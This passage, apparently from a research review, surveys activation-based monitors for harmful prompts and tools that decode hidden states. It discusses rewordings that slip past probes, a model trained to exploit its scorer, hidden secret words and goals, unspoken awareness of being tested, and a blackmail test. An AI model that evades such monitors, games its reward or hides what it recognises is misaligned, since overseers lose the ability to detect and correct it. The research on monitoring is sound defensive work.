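Training adjusts w and b until the formula gives the correct labels a high probability. With w = (−3, 3) and b = 0, the new state (0.2, 0.9) gets a probability of 0.89. Logistic regression can use any pattern that separates the training prompts, including an accidental one, so the direction of w need not follow the line between the class means.

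### One direction at one layer

The simplest monitor applies one of these readouts to a single layer. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, tested this design on a wide range of subjects with four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and four encoders, which turn text into vectors but do not generate text. For each subject area, they computed an LDA direction at every layer from 250 safe and 250 unsafe prompts. They selected the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 further prompts and trained a linear classifier on that layer alone.

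Their results are F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR)

A perfect monitor scores 1. The score also depends on the share of inputs that are harmful. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.67 if half of the inputs are harmful and 0.91 if 84 per cent are.

With Llama-3.2-3B and logistic regression, F1 was 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law and between 0.80 and 0.83 for social media. It was 0.88 for prompt injection, where an input tries to override the model's instructions, and 0.75 for implicit hate speech. The group also tested 16 languages other than English, with only 200 training prompts in each. The same model's scores ranged from 0.750 in Arabic to 0.835 in German.

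The probes on Llama-3.2-3B beat every text monitor in the English tests. Granite Guardian, the strongest text monitor on finance, reached 0.875 there. The probes had learned from 500 labelled examples of each test's own rules, while the text monitors had to apply the rules they came with, so part of the probes' advantage must come from those examples.

The exact layer hardly mattered in the easier areas. For prompts about education, the AUROC of Llama-3.2-3B stayed between 0.98 and 0.99 from layer 9 to layer 28, the last. It was already 0.91 after the first layer, which suggests that much of the signal comes from vocabulary. Hate speech was harder, with AUROC peaking at 0.83 in layer 13. A hundred labelled prompts were enough to find a good layer for a known subject and language. These results weaken the objection that a builder cannot know which layer to use.

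The experiment does not fully support the paper's title, though. Ermellino's group fitted a separate direction for each domain and each language, and did not report how well the German direction works in Arabic or the finance direction on hate speech. Harm signals in English and Bashkir peak at different layers, which gives reason to doubt that one direction would work for every language and domain. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) trains separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, and finds that their directions lie in a space with far fewer than 55 dimensions. Different harms therefore have much in common in the hidden states, but a single direction can miss part of what distinguishes each one from harmless text.

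Ermellino and colleagues also describe their direction as causal, but their experiment does not support this. They subtracted the direction from the hidden states of unsafe prompts and passed the result back to the same probe, which then classified nearly all of them as safe. The probe's score is w · h + b, so subtracting enough of w must lower it, while subtracting a random direction hardly changes it because that direction is nearly at right angles to w. The language model never processed the altered states, so the experiment cannot show any effect on what it writes.

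*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) makes a better case for using one layer, because its test data differed greatly from its training data. Its probes use activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers to flag conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. High stakes do not imply bad intentions, so an alarm is a reason to examine the conversation more closely rather than refuse the request.

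GPT-4o wrote the training prompts, but its first attempts relied too heavily on telltale words. The researchers therefore had it invent situations first and then write prompts for them in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also ran a classifier based only on which words occur in a text, and removed prompts it could classify from words like "minor" or "trivial". On six other datasets, including real chats and medical records, the probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91. They performed about as well as text monitors built from language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation.

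At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55 per cent. A probe that read only the last token consistently did poorly, while the successful probes combined all tokens of the conversation. Adding only 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the results.

The filtering did not fully remove the dependence on particular words. A probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss harmful prompts, such as those that advocated "responsible money laundering".

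### Sentinel and its choice of layers

A probe on a single layer may work well on ordinary prompts but fail when someone rewords them. Liu and colleagues base Sentinel on this possibility. At each layer, they trained a probe with 100 intermediate units, then modified harmful prompts in 16 ways. Some versions began or ended with a remark that the content was fictional or artistic. Others asked the model to imagine being a detective, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about flowers in bloom. For each version and layer, they measured the share of harmful prompts that the probe still flagged.

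No single layer detected every type of prompt well. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with an added opening were easy to detect in early layers but much harder to detect in deep ones. Added endings mainly disrupted detection in the intermediate layers. In Qwen3-4B, early layers caught most prompts that opened with a claim to be fictional, but the last layers missed most of them. The researchers conclude that different layers rarely miss the same prompts, so a monitor that reads several layers can compensate for the failures of each.

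They also report that rewording prompts to change their meaning or setting reduced the models' refusals by 41 per cent but the performance of mid-layer probes by only 6 per cent.

Sentinel turns the idea into an algorithm with four steps:

1. Train a probe for each layer and keep the layers whose AUROC exceeds a threshold.
2. Give each remaining layer a list of its average scores on the different rewordings.
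3. Start with the layer that has the highest AUROC. Go through the others in order, and add a layer only if its list has a low cosine similarity to the list of every layer already chosen.
4. Train a classifier on the hidden states of the chosen layers, joined into one long vector.

Suppose layer 3 scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) on three rewordings, layer 4 scores (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) and layer 20 scores (0.2, 0.6, 0.9). The cosine similarity is 0.998 between layers 3 and 4, and 0.56 between layers 3 and 20. With a threshold of 0.9, the algorithm keeps layers 3 and 20 and drops layer 4, which fails on the same rewording as layer 3.

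The paper describes the last step inconsistently. In one passage, logistic regression combines the outputs of the probes. In the algorithm, logistic regression is applied to the joined hidden states, while the implementation section mentions a small network with 100 intermediate units. Both the network and logistic regression on the hidden states stay below the stated limit of five million parameters, so the limit does not show which was used. For Qwen3-8B, with eight chosen layers of 4,096 numbers each, the network would need about 3.3 million weights and logistic regression about 33,000.

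The algorithm chose layers 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28 and 32 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B, and layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The exact choice does not seem critical, since swapping one set for a less suitable one with similar correlations lowered accuracy only from 93.2 to 90.3 per cent.

The argument about blind spots has two weaknesses. First, the detection rates cover only harmful prompts. If a remark about fiction made an early-layer probe flag any text, even harmless text, the layer would appear excellent at detecting that rewording. Adding the same openings and endings to harmless prompts would test for this.

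The other weakness is that Sentinel reads only the last token of the prompt, which an added opening leaves in place but an added ending replaces. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine distance between the hidden states of the original and altered prompts was 0.09 for added openings and 0.47 for added endings. Liu's group interprets the small distance as camouflage and the large one as disruption of the model's representations. The change of last token probably explains much of the difference, and a monitor that read several tokens might not have the same weakness.

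### Explicit captions and home scenes

The detailed results for Sentinel cover six models with up to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of prompts for image generators, mostly requests for sexual or violent pictures, its accuracy was between 88 and 99.5 per cent, compared with 52 to 83 per cent for Llama Guard 3. Neither Sentinel nor Llama Guard made any false alarms on these sets. The models themselves made none either when asked to rate each prompt, so the harmless prompts must have been easy to recognise.

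The training data may explain why they were easy for Sentinel in particular. Its harmful examples are 1,000 captions of explicit images from the internet. Its harmless examples are 1,000 sentences by an OpenAI model that was asked to depict "the beauty of home life" in no more than 20 words. The two sets differ in topic and mood, although Liu and colleagues consider them structurally matched because both consist of short descriptions of scenes. Neither set contains ordinary questions, programming tasks or requests for weapons. A probe could separate the two sets perfectly by detecting sexual vocabulary, or by detecting cosy domestic scenes and flagging everything else.

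Results from the early layers support the same conclusion. In Qwen3-4B, the probes learned almost nothing from the vectors before the first layer but separated the two sets well after it. One round of attention gives the last token's vector information about which words appear in the prompt, and that may be enough to separate these two sets. The algorithm chose layer 1 for five of the six models.

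The problem is clear on a fourth dataset, which contains 5,350 toxic and neutral texts from tweets and other sources. Sentinel's accuracy on it was about 84 per cent for every model. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 84 per cent of the texts are toxic and that Sentinel flagged between 91 and 100 per cent of the neutral ones. Flagging every text would have given about the same accuracy. The AUROCs in the main results, between 0.60 and 0.78, show that the scores contain some information. But at a false positive rate of 5 per cent, Sentinel would have caught only 27 to 37 per cent of the toxic texts.

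The jailbreak test raises a similar doubt. Sentinel scored 91 per cent on a set of 5,000 prompts, compared with 72 per cent for JBShield, the best of three other monitors that use a model's internals. Ermellino's group describes the same set as a mixture of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, but Liu's group describes it as jailbreaks only and gives 91.1 per cent as both the accuracy and the share of prompts flagged. If the test left out the harmless prompts, it did not measure false alarms.

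Without further training, Sentinel distinguished harmful multi-turn conversations from harmless ones with 97 per cent accuracy. This suggests that it does not simply flag everything except home scenes, because such a monitor would also have flagged the harmless conversations, which contained ordinary follow-up instructions. However, the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections and may also differ in style.

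Some of the reported comparisons are also unreliable. When Qwen3-8B rated prompts from 0 for harmful to 100 for safe, its AUROC on the three sets of image prompts was between 0.005 and 0.03. Values that close to zero mean the ranking was almost perfectly reversed. Most likely, the researchers forgot to reverse the scale. If so, the correct values would be between 0.97 and 0.995, and Sentinel's large lead over this baseline would almost disappear.

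The benchmark results do not include a monitor that reads only the best single layer and is trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of Sentinel's performance on ordinary inputs comes from combining layers. The paper does compare one layer with several when an attacker knows the monitor, and the monitor using several layers was harder to fool. A fairer test of the method would use harmless training prompts on many subjects, including explicit vocabulary in innocent contexts, and would keep whole categories of harm out of training for use in the evaluation.

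### SIREN and the selection of neurons

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SIREN on much broader data, the training portions of seven safety benchmarks, which contain harmful and harmless prompts as well as model answers. SIREN averages each layer's vectors over all tokens, whereas Sentinel uses only the last token's vector. It then selects individual numbers (which the paper calls neurons) within the averaged vectors before combining layers.

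At each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty. This penalty grows with the absolute size of the weights, so training pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons towards zero. They then computed each neuron's share of the total:

share of neuron j = |w_j| / (|w_1| + … + |w_D|)

SIREN keeps neurons in order of share, largest first, until their combined share exceeds a chosen threshold. If four neurons have shares of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.75, it keeps the first two.

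Each layer also receives a weight according to the F1 score f of its probe on separate validation data:

α = (f − f_min) / (f_max − f_min)

If three layers score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79, their weights are 0, 0.56 and 1. The weakest layer therefore contributes nothing, even if it would have caught something the others missed. Sentinel's selection rule could keep such a layer if its probe passed the first threshold. SIREN multiplies the selected neurons by the weights of their layers, joins them into one vector and passes it to a small neural network.

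Jiao and colleagues compared SIREN with text monitors that other developers had fine-tuned from the same underlying models. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless inputs, so a monitor gains little by flagging everything.

| Underlying model | SIREN | Text monitor built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.817 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.857 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
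| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.770 |

The SIREN version for Qwen3-4B has 14 million trainable parameters and took six hours to train on one graphics processor. SIREN's margins over the text monitors are smaller for Qwen than for Llama, and the Qwen text monitors beat it on two of the seven benchmarks. SIREN also had the advantage of training on examples from all seven. It still outperformed the text monitors on an eighth benchmark of reasoning written by other models, which was not in its training data.

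In these tests, SIREN used an ordinary language model to read finished prompts and answers. Unlike in the usual picture of a representation monitor, this model need not be the one that wrote the answer, so an operator could use SIREN as a text monitor in front of any commercial system. The results show that the reading model's intermediate layers contain useful information about harm, but they don't establish that SIREN can detect something in the writing model that is missing from its text.

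In Qwen3-4B, the best single-layer probe was in the middle of the model and reached an F1 of about 0.79. SIREN, which combines layers, scored 0.08 higher. Weighting the layers by performance rather than equally added 0.013 in each of the two smallest models. The 0.08 gain may not come entirely from combining layers, because the single-layer probes were linear and SIREN's final classifier is not. Training the same kind of network on the best layer alone would show how much of that gain comes from the other layers.

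Selecting neurons made SIREN smaller with little loss in F1. For Llama-3.2-1B, it reached an F1 of 0.840 with 571 of about 32,700 available neurons, 0.858 with 4,214, and 0.857 with all of them.

### Multi-layer prototypes

Using centroids is a simpler way to combine layers. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM), which stores a safe and an unsafe mean for each layer, together with one covariance matrix that both classes share. The paper calls these means prototypes. MLPM uses the output of each layer's feed-forward part at the last token of the prompt, rather than the full hidden state.

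For each layer l, the method converts the two Mahalanobis distances into a probability of harm:

P(l) = e^−d_u / (e^−d_u + e^−d_s)

where d_u and d_s are the distances to the unsafe and the safe mean. The paper's own formula omits the minus signs, which would give the more distant class the higher probability, so this is presumably a misprint. With distances of 2.15 and 3.01, as in the earlier example, the probability of harm is 0.70. The monitor then adds up the layers' probabilities with learned weights and converts the sum into a final probability:

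score = σ(w(1) P(1) + … + w(L) P(L))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in logistic regression. An L1 penalty sets the weights of many layers to zero, so the monitor can skip those layers at run time. Unlike Sentinel and SIREN, MLPM gives the final step only one number per layer, so that step has little capacity to learn accidental combinations of neurons from different layers.

The researchers trained MLPM on a public collection of harmful, harmless and adversarial prompts and tested it on eight datasets. With OLMo2-7B, its average F1 was 0.902, compared with 0.889 for WildGuard, the best text monitor tested. With models of similar size from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, it scored between 0.860 and 0.883, above most text monitors but below WildGuard. About 1,000 training prompts were enough for competitive results.

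The average F1 is a generous measure here because two of the eight datasets contain no harmless prompts, and a third has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1 on the first two and 0.950 on the third, where MLPM with Llama-8B scored 0.947. Other tests show that MLPM does distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. With the same model, it flagged only 0.8 per cent of ordinary prompts, including mathematics problems, programming tasks and quiz questions. It also scored 0.974 on XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look malicious. There is therefore much better evidence for MLPM than for Sentinel that it can avoid flagging harmless text.

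Chrabąszcz and colleagues also varied the distance measure and the number of layers separately, which makes it possible to compare the two. The table gives the average F1 for each combination:

| Distance and layers | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, last layer | 0.772 | 0.774 | 0.836 | 0.750 |
| Ordinary, several layers | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.857 | 0.790 |
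| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.863 | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.854 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.883 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.860 |

Switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance at the last layer raised F1 by 0.080 on average. Adding more layers raised it by 0.039 with ordinary distance but only 0.017 with Mahalanobis distance. The extra layers seem to have partly made up for the weaker readout, ordinary distance. A builder with limited time should therefore improve the readout before adding layers.

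Even the 0.017 gain may overstate the value of combining layers, because the baseline is the last layer rather than the best one. The gain was largest in Mistral, at 0.034, where the learned weights concentrate on the middle layers. It was only 0.007 in OLMo2, where they concentrate on the final layers. That is the pattern to expect if much of the benefit came from using a better layer. Combining layers may still help somewhat, since a small selection of layers did better in the researchers' tests than either one layer or all of them.

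## Decoding hidden states into words

A probe may give a hidden state a 0.9 probability of harm, but an operator can't tell from that number what the harm is. The proposed defence monitors meaning, so it needs a tool that turns hidden states into words or named concepts. Several tools do this, and the sentence "We walked along the river and sat on the bank" helps show how they differ. A good decoder should show, from the hidden state of "bank", that the word means the edge of a river.

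### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the model's output matrix, W_U, to an intermediate hidden state instead of the final one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The calculation skips all the remaining layers.

Suppose hidden states had two numbers and the vocabulary had three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0) for "shore", (0, 1) for "loan" and (1, 1) for "and". Without the rescaling, the state (2, 1) gives these tokens scores of 2, 1 and 3, and probabilities of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The top token is "and" because the lens ranks tokens by how likely they are to follow "bank". The meaning of "bank" appears only indirectly, in "shore" scoring higher than "loan".

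The lens can also fail outright. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, so it would decode "bank" as "bank". In GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured certain tokens. Its predictions, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers, on a measure that is 0 for identical predictions. On the same measure, the predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

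One cause is that layers store the same information in different ways. If an earlier layer held the two numbers from the example in reverse order, as (1, 2), the logit lens would rank "loan" above "shore". The tuned lens corrects this with a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

In the example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers would restore the right order. Belrose's group trained A and b to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. This training needs about 65 million tokens of ordinary text but no labelled examples. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens matched the final predictions much better than the logit lens did. The gain is not consistent for hidden states that represent parts of images, where *LatentLens* (2026) reports an increase of 1.8 percentage points in interpretable readings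 for one combination of models and losses for three others.

The tuned lens still predicts only the next token, so information about "bank" that does not affect that token can drop out. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which also covers words the model might write later. For each layer l, the researchers measured how a small change in a hidden state at token t changes the final hidden states at t and every later token t′. They averaged these effects over a thousand prompts:

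J(l) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(l) h))

For "bank", the list could therefore include "water" or "shore" even if the next token is "and". When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In safety tests, it sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Removing the representations behind these words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before, which is evidence that they affect what it does.

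The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and switch to showing the next token in the last few, so a monitor using this lens cannot follow meaning through the whole forward pass. The basic lens also covers only single-token words, a limit that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to remove.

With 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, decoding one hidden state with the output matrix takes about 410 million multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion per token, so decoding all 32 of its layers at every token would take more computation than running the model. Following a few chosen words takes far less. In the Jacobian lens, each word has a fixed direction at each layer, and its score is the dot product of that direction with the hidden state, apart from a scaling factor that all words share.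 Following a hundred words takes about as much computation as running a hundred linear probes, and it doesn't require labelled prompts. But the operator has to choose the words in advance and won't see unexpected ones.

### Patchscopes

The lenses list tokens, while Patchscopes lets the model write a description. The procedure, from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, has four steps:

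1. Run the original sentence and save the hidden state of "bank" at the chosen layer.
2. If necessary, transform the state with a function f, for example to fit another model.
3. Run a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the hidden state of X with the transformed state and let the model continue.

The second prompt does not mention a river, so if the description does, the information must come from the saved state or from the model's own associations with it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, that the layers after the replacement can add information the saved state did not contain.

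The best illustration of Patchscopes uses the last word of "Alexander the Great". Across successive layers, the method decoded the word's hidden state first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression and finally as Alexander. The researchers also tested how well Patchscopes recovers the model's next token, using a second prompt made of repeated words. From layer 10 upwards, it did better than both the logit lens and a tuned lens in four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. However, the tuned lens was a simplified version fitted by linear regression, so the comparison may be unfair to the original. On twelve tests of factual and everyday knowledge, Patchscopes beat trained probes in six and did about as well in five.

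The results depend heavily on the second prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a test with averaged hidden states from scientific documents in Qwen3-4B. When the prompt asked for the topic, the model generated a reply that the document was empty. A prompt that began a scientific abstract recovered some of the topic, but 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Hidden states averaged over a document are probably harder to decode than the hidden state of a single word. Each description also requires a new run of the second prompt and another forward pass for each token generated.

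### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a hidden state as a short list of active features. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two formulas, one to compute the features and one to rebuild the hidden state from them:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The vector z has many more entries than h. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of z at zero. For "bank", z might contain 2.1 for a feature about shorelines, 0.8 for one about outdoor leisure and 0 for one about finance.

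Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces features without names. To label a feature, a person or another language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. A feature that responds to edges of all kinds could be labelled "rivers" if those texts were all about rivers. A monitor would then report a river when the text is about the edge of a table. SAEs also add computation. One with 65,536 features needs about 270 million multiplications to encode a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and each layer usually needs its own SAE.

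Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features do not seem to make better detectors than ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares the two on many classification datasets. Classifiers built on SAE features did better on some but had no consistent advantage.

### Activation oracles

A model can also learn to answer questions about hidden states. In LatentQA, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises, researchers fine-tune a language model on hidden states paired with questions and known answers. For instance, if the original prompt told an assistant to talk like a pirate, the question might be about the assistant's tone. Patchscopes lacks this training, so the model receives inputs that it never learned to interpret.

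Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such decoders on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the monitored model. Its prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state and a question, for example "Does this word refer to money or to a river?" After the second layer, the method adds the saved state v to the placeholder's own state h:

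h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula scales v to the length of h, so the same oracle can read states of different sizes from different layers. The training data contained about a million examples, including yes-or-no classifications, questions about system prompts, and a task in which the oracle predicted the words before or after the saved states. Training took 10 hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B.

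The group tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle found the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best other tool that reads hidden states. It could not have copied the word from the prompts, because the word did not appear in them. In another test, the models followed a hidden instruction, which the oracle identified in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for the best other tool.

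A correct answer about ordinary text is weaker evidence of what the monitored model has worked out. An oracle might reconstruct "walked along the river" from the hidden state of "bank" and work out the word's meaning itself, even if the monitored model had not. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" does not prove that a concept is absent.

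### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a hidden state without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two language models. The verbaliser receives a hidden state and writes a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

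loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

On three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals. This loss does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another model. Some early runs without that step produced garbled text, even though reconstruction improved.

One reason not to use questions is that they can suggest their own answers. When the group trained oracles with the LatentQA data, changing the wording of the question shifted scores by about 10 per cent in either direction, and the oracles confidently made things up. NLAs also invent details. For "bank", a description might correctly mention a riverside walk but wrongly place it on the Thames. Given a text about Korean history, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Broad themes were right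 more often than specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such descriptions let a reader tell a true claim from a false one. In all 320 comparisons, a true description matched its hidden state better than descriptions from other conversations did. A harder test changed a single claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The true version then matched better only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is close to chance. The reconstructor made these comparisons using the original hidden state, which a human reader would not have.

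Denamganaï's test treated the NLA's original description as true, although such descriptions often contain invented details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. It also covered only one NLA. The test is still relevant because a monitor would often depend on a single detail, since descriptions of a harmful and a harmless request may differ by one word.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions by using a second model at the end of training to reward claims that the original text confirmed and penalise those it contradicted. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The second model can check only claims about the text, so this method does not directly prevent false claims about what the monitored model intends.

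NLAs use by far the most compute of these tools. Each description takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente's group considers it impractical to decode every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Tests against probes and plain text

Anthropic has used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested but does not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and flagged an answer if any description mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations, both about designing tests. The share of flagged answers exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned a test in its text. The share rose when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test and fell when they steered it away.

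*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that these experiments do not show that the model believes it is being tested. A hidden state that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. This may not matter for detection, because any state that reliably distinguishes tests from real use can trigger an alarm. But it does matter to a person who uses the description to decide what to do.

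NLAs also helped audit a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify this as the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They showed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

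None of this shows that a decoder detects harm better than a probe trained for the purpose, and few studies compare the two directly. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes to detect deception, and adds an activation oracle as a second check only when a model denied having a hidden goal. The researchers did not use oracles elsewhere because they take far more compute to run. They also note that an oracle is built from much the same model it monitors, so the two might collude in a way a simple probe cannot.

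The evidence for decoders is less favourable when they are compared with reading the conversation. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Adding the outputs of activation oracles, NLAs or SAEs did not improve the predictions over reading the conversation alone. These outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the NLA descriptions explicitly linked the two for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. The study tested explanation rather than harm detection, but it shows that decoded text can repeat much of what a reader of the conversation already knows.

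Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language, a blogger's age and a book's period more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the text alone. Part of the benefit of decoding may therefore disappear when a strong enough model reads the text.

### Choosing tokens and layers

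A live monitor cannot decode every hidden state. An NLA would generate about 3.2 million tokens to describe all 6,400 hidden states of a 100-token prompt in Qwen2.5-32B.

Random sampling of tokens saves computation but can miss the important ones. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA flagged fewer of these answers than a reader of the text did, because the 50 sampled tokens rarely fell in the short passage where Claude voiced its suspicion. When a word is ambiguous, a monitor should also decode a later token, in case the clue to the word's meaning comes after it.

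Averaging the hidden states of neighbouring tokens reduces the number of descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing found that whether this loses information depends on how many tokens the information is spread across. The secret words in their test models showed up mainly at the start of the answer, so averaging over more tokens made them harder to find. When a model invented a fact, signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the window became longer than that passage.

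The best layer to decode also varies. An NLA that Bazzani and Mossing had trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B revealed six of the secret words more reliably when given states from earlier layers. They then built a version that reads layers 8 to 35 together and writes a single description. This version was more sensitive to information in early layers and did about as well or better on the other tests. It comes closest to the monitoring at many depths required by the proposal, and it requires one description per token. But a single description does not show at which layer a meaning appeared or disappeared, so a monitor would still have to decode several layers separately to detect a change from one meaning to another.

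### Comparing the decoded meaning with the text

A monitor could check whether the visible text and the hidden state seem to differ in meaning. For example, it could prompt a model that sees only the text for the meaning of "bank", and prompt a decoder for the word's meaning in the hidden state. If the text indicates a riverbank but the decoder's output is "money", either the monitored model has misread the word or the decoder is wrong. Repeating the test at neighbouring tokens and layers would help to tell which, because decoding errors recur less often than correct claims.

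The monitor should compare a word's decoded meaning with its ordinary meaning in the text, not with its most common meaning. "Bank" often refers to money, so a monitor that used this meaning would raise an alarm whenever a text mentioned the bank of a river. Most differences would also be harmless misunderstandings, so the monitor should raise an alarm only if the decoded meaning is dangerous and the ordinary reading of the text is not.

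According to Denamganaï's analysis, a monitor that reads both the text and the hidden states can beat a text monitor only on questions that the text leaves open. A monitor that reads only the hidden states can do worse than a text monitor, because hidden states may omit details of the text. The sentence about the river already makes the meaning of "bank" clear, so it can show whether a decoder works, but not whether decoding hidden states would help a monitor.

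The monitor must also turn the decoder's answers into decisions without a person reading them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a way to do this with an activation oracle. The oracle has to answer with one of two words, and the researchers subtract one word's score from the other's. They ask the question twice, swapping the order of the options, and average the two differences. If "river" scores 2 points higher than "money" in one order and 1 point higher in the other, the final score is 1.5. An operator can set a threshold on this score and measure its true and false positive rates, as with any probe. The method takes only two short runs of the oracle per question, but the operator has to know which question to ask.

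Free descriptions need a second model to grade them. Fraser-Taliente's grader had to distinguish descriptions that referred to a test from those that described a task in the style of one. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. That may not be good enough for a monitor that raises an alarm if any of an answer's 50 descriptions looks suspicious. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless description in a thousand, and its errors are independent, about 5 per cent of harmless answers will trigger an alarm. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, 39 per cent will.

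## Whether the path across layers adds evidence

A monitor that has a score for every layer can use how high the scores are, how they change with depth, or both. If the change matters, no single layer can replace the full sequence, which would be the best argument for following meaning through the whole forward pass. Suppose two prompts have these harmfulness scores at five successive layers:

- Prompt A: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4
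- Prompt B: 0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.4

A monitor that reads only the last layer can't distinguish them, but other measures can:

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average score | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Total rise | 0.4 | 0 |
| Path length | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of steps that go up | 1 | 0.5 |
| Curvature | 0 | 0.57 |
| First layer above 0.15 | third | first |

Total rise is the last score minus the first. Path length is the sum of the sizes of all the steps, whether they go up or down, so for prompt B it is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4. Curvature is the average size of the difference between one step and the next.

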